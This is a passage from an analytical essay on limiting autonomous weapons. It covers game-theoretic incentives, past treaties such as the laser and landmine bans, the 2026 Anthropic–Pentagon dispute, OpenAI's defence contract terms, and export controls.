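The result depends on the assumption that dropping the decision point is worth 4 when the rival keeps it. If unreliable weapons would hit friendly troops or start fights that nobody ordered, dropping it might be worth only 2.5. Each state would then prefer to keep the decision point as long as it trusted the other to do so, and inspections would only have to reassure each that the other was keeping it. Altmann seems to see it this way, arguing that a ban would serve states' own "enlightened" security interests. But as the software improves, dropping the decision point will probably become more valuable. If its value reached 6, *pF* would have to exceed 3 to protect a state that keeps the decision point.

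### Earlier agreements

In 1995 the CCW's members banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Gubrud and Altmann list this among several agreements that states regularly respect without inspections. Armies gave up little, since they had other ways to disable soldiers and could keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. They may gain much more by dropping the human decision point than by blinding enemies. Doctors can also recognise injuries from a blinding laser, whereas the damage from a strike looks the same whether or not a person approved it.

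The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines covers a weapon that many armies valued. Its members report and destroy their stocks, and must punish violations under their own laws. Gubrud and Altmann also credit the civil-society Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which acts as an unofficial inspector. Even so, the treaty has lost support where the military threat grew. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025, after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, that they would leave. All five border Russia, which never joined. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty.

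In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that the two countries can accept human control for at least one kind of weapon. But the statement was short and non-binding, defined no terms, and gave neither side a way to verify that the other complies. Neither leader gave up anything they wanted, because leaders have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves. By contrast, a general may gain from letting a tactical drone attack without human approval, and risks far less if it makes a mistake.

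These agreements suggest that states keep uninspected promises when they would gain little by breaking them. They would gain a lot by breaking a rule that limited how they defend a city or a ship against missiles, so exempting such defences may strengthen the rest of a treaty. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a narrow exemption for defences against incoming projectiles. It would require a person to supervise the system, which would wait for a human decision as long as it safely could.

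### Conditions set by AI companies

A supplier can also require a human decision by refusing to sell AI for weapons that work without one. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, challenged such a refusal in a dispute with Anthropic.

#### Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". This limit was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. These dates and the policy's wording come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

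In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its AI without the restrictions.

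Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic (2026) explained to an appeals court that the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, which led to two cases.

- In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation provisionally in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.
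- In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge thought that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

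On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

The government's best argument is that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote this in April, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a commander needs to know that software will work during an operation. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

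Neither case can force the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's condition. Even Judge Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier, and protects Anthropic only from punishment beyond losing the department's business.

#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. The contract language OpenAI published has a narrower ban, which allows all lawful purposes and bars the AI from directing such weapons on its own only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

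This condition therefore depends largely on rules the Pentagon writes. Because Directive 3000.09 does not require a separate human decision for each attack, the contract's wording does not require one either.

OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy would not weaken the limit, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) disagree in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* Courts normally read "lawful" to mean lawful at the time someone acts. In a 1996 case about savings banks, the Supreme Court read similar wording in a contract as a duty to obey future laws, not as a promise that the law would stay the same.

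They are probably right about the wording, though they also doubt that even an explicit clause freezing today's law would bind the government. But a contract can set a fixed limit without freezing the law, because a customer can agree to use a product less widely than the law allows, as the Pentagon did under Anthropic's earlier policy. OpenAI could have asked for a plain ban on directing autonomous weapons. The published wording does not contain one, and the 2 March update added terms only on surveillance and intelligence agencies.

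OpenAI also relies on technical limits. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, and the company runs its own safety software and keeps its cleared staff involved. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that must work while jammed. But a drone with a working link could take its target from a model in a distant data centre, and stopping that use would depend on OpenAI's software and staff detecting it. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI says it can verify how the military uses its models.

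Customers may also put pressure on such safeguards. In September, Biddle used records obtained through a lawsuit to report, in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), that the Pentagon had sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the signed contract, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026).

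#### What a refusal achieves

According to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May with eight AI companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Warren's office complained that the department had released no meaningful information about limits in the contracts. The Miami Herald reported that the companies accepted "any lawful use".

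Suppliers are in much the same position as the two states in the game. Each might prefer that all of them insist on a human decision, but a supplier that insists alone loses the contract to another company. A shared condition would be stronger, though competition law could make it risky for companies to agree on one, and they could not bind suppliers in other countries.

One company's refusal can still hinder the customer. According to the court order, the Pentagon kept seeking a deal with Anthropic after the designation, which suggests that Claude was not easy to replace. But the refusal hinders the customer only until a rival's model is as good. The dispute also concerned large general-purpose models, while a munition that recognises radar trucks can use small, specialised software from an ordinary defence contractor.

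### Armed groups and exports

Armed groups cannot join the CCW, although its rules can bind them during a civil war in some member states. No treaty organisation could collect sealed records from a militia that hides its control stations, and a group that already attacks civilians has little to fear from a new rule, so *p* and *F* in the game are both close to zero.

Some armed groups want recognition, which gives outsiders a little influence over them. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has persuaded dozens of these groups to renounce anti-personnel mines. A similar pledge on autonomous weapons would be harder to check and would attract the groups that least needed restraining. Controlling factories and components is a more practical way to restrict other groups, because it doesn't depend on their promises.

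Exports can undermine a rule even if the exporting state obeys it. A manufacturer could lawfully sell a drone that waits for an operator's approval, and the buyer could later change the software to remove that step. Gubrud and Altmann's proposed convention would ban the transfer of autonomous weapons and require its members to register remotely operated ones, but a buyer outside the convention would not be bound by these rules.

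The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its members to assess whether a buyer might use weapons to commit serious violations of humanitarian law, but not whether a person will approve each attack. China has joined the treaty, but Russia has not, and the United States signed it without ratifying it. Software is also harder to stop at a border than a missile, and a buyer that can write its own does not need to import it.

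Exporters have some influence after a sale, because buyers need spare parts, ammunition and updates. A government could sell armed drones only to states that agree to keep sealed records, and stop supplying any that refuse an inspection. This would work best for large, complex aircraft that few countries make, and much less well for small drones built from commercial parts. Altmann counts around 30 countries that produce or develop armed uncrewed aircraft, so a buyer who dislikes one seller's conditions can often find another.
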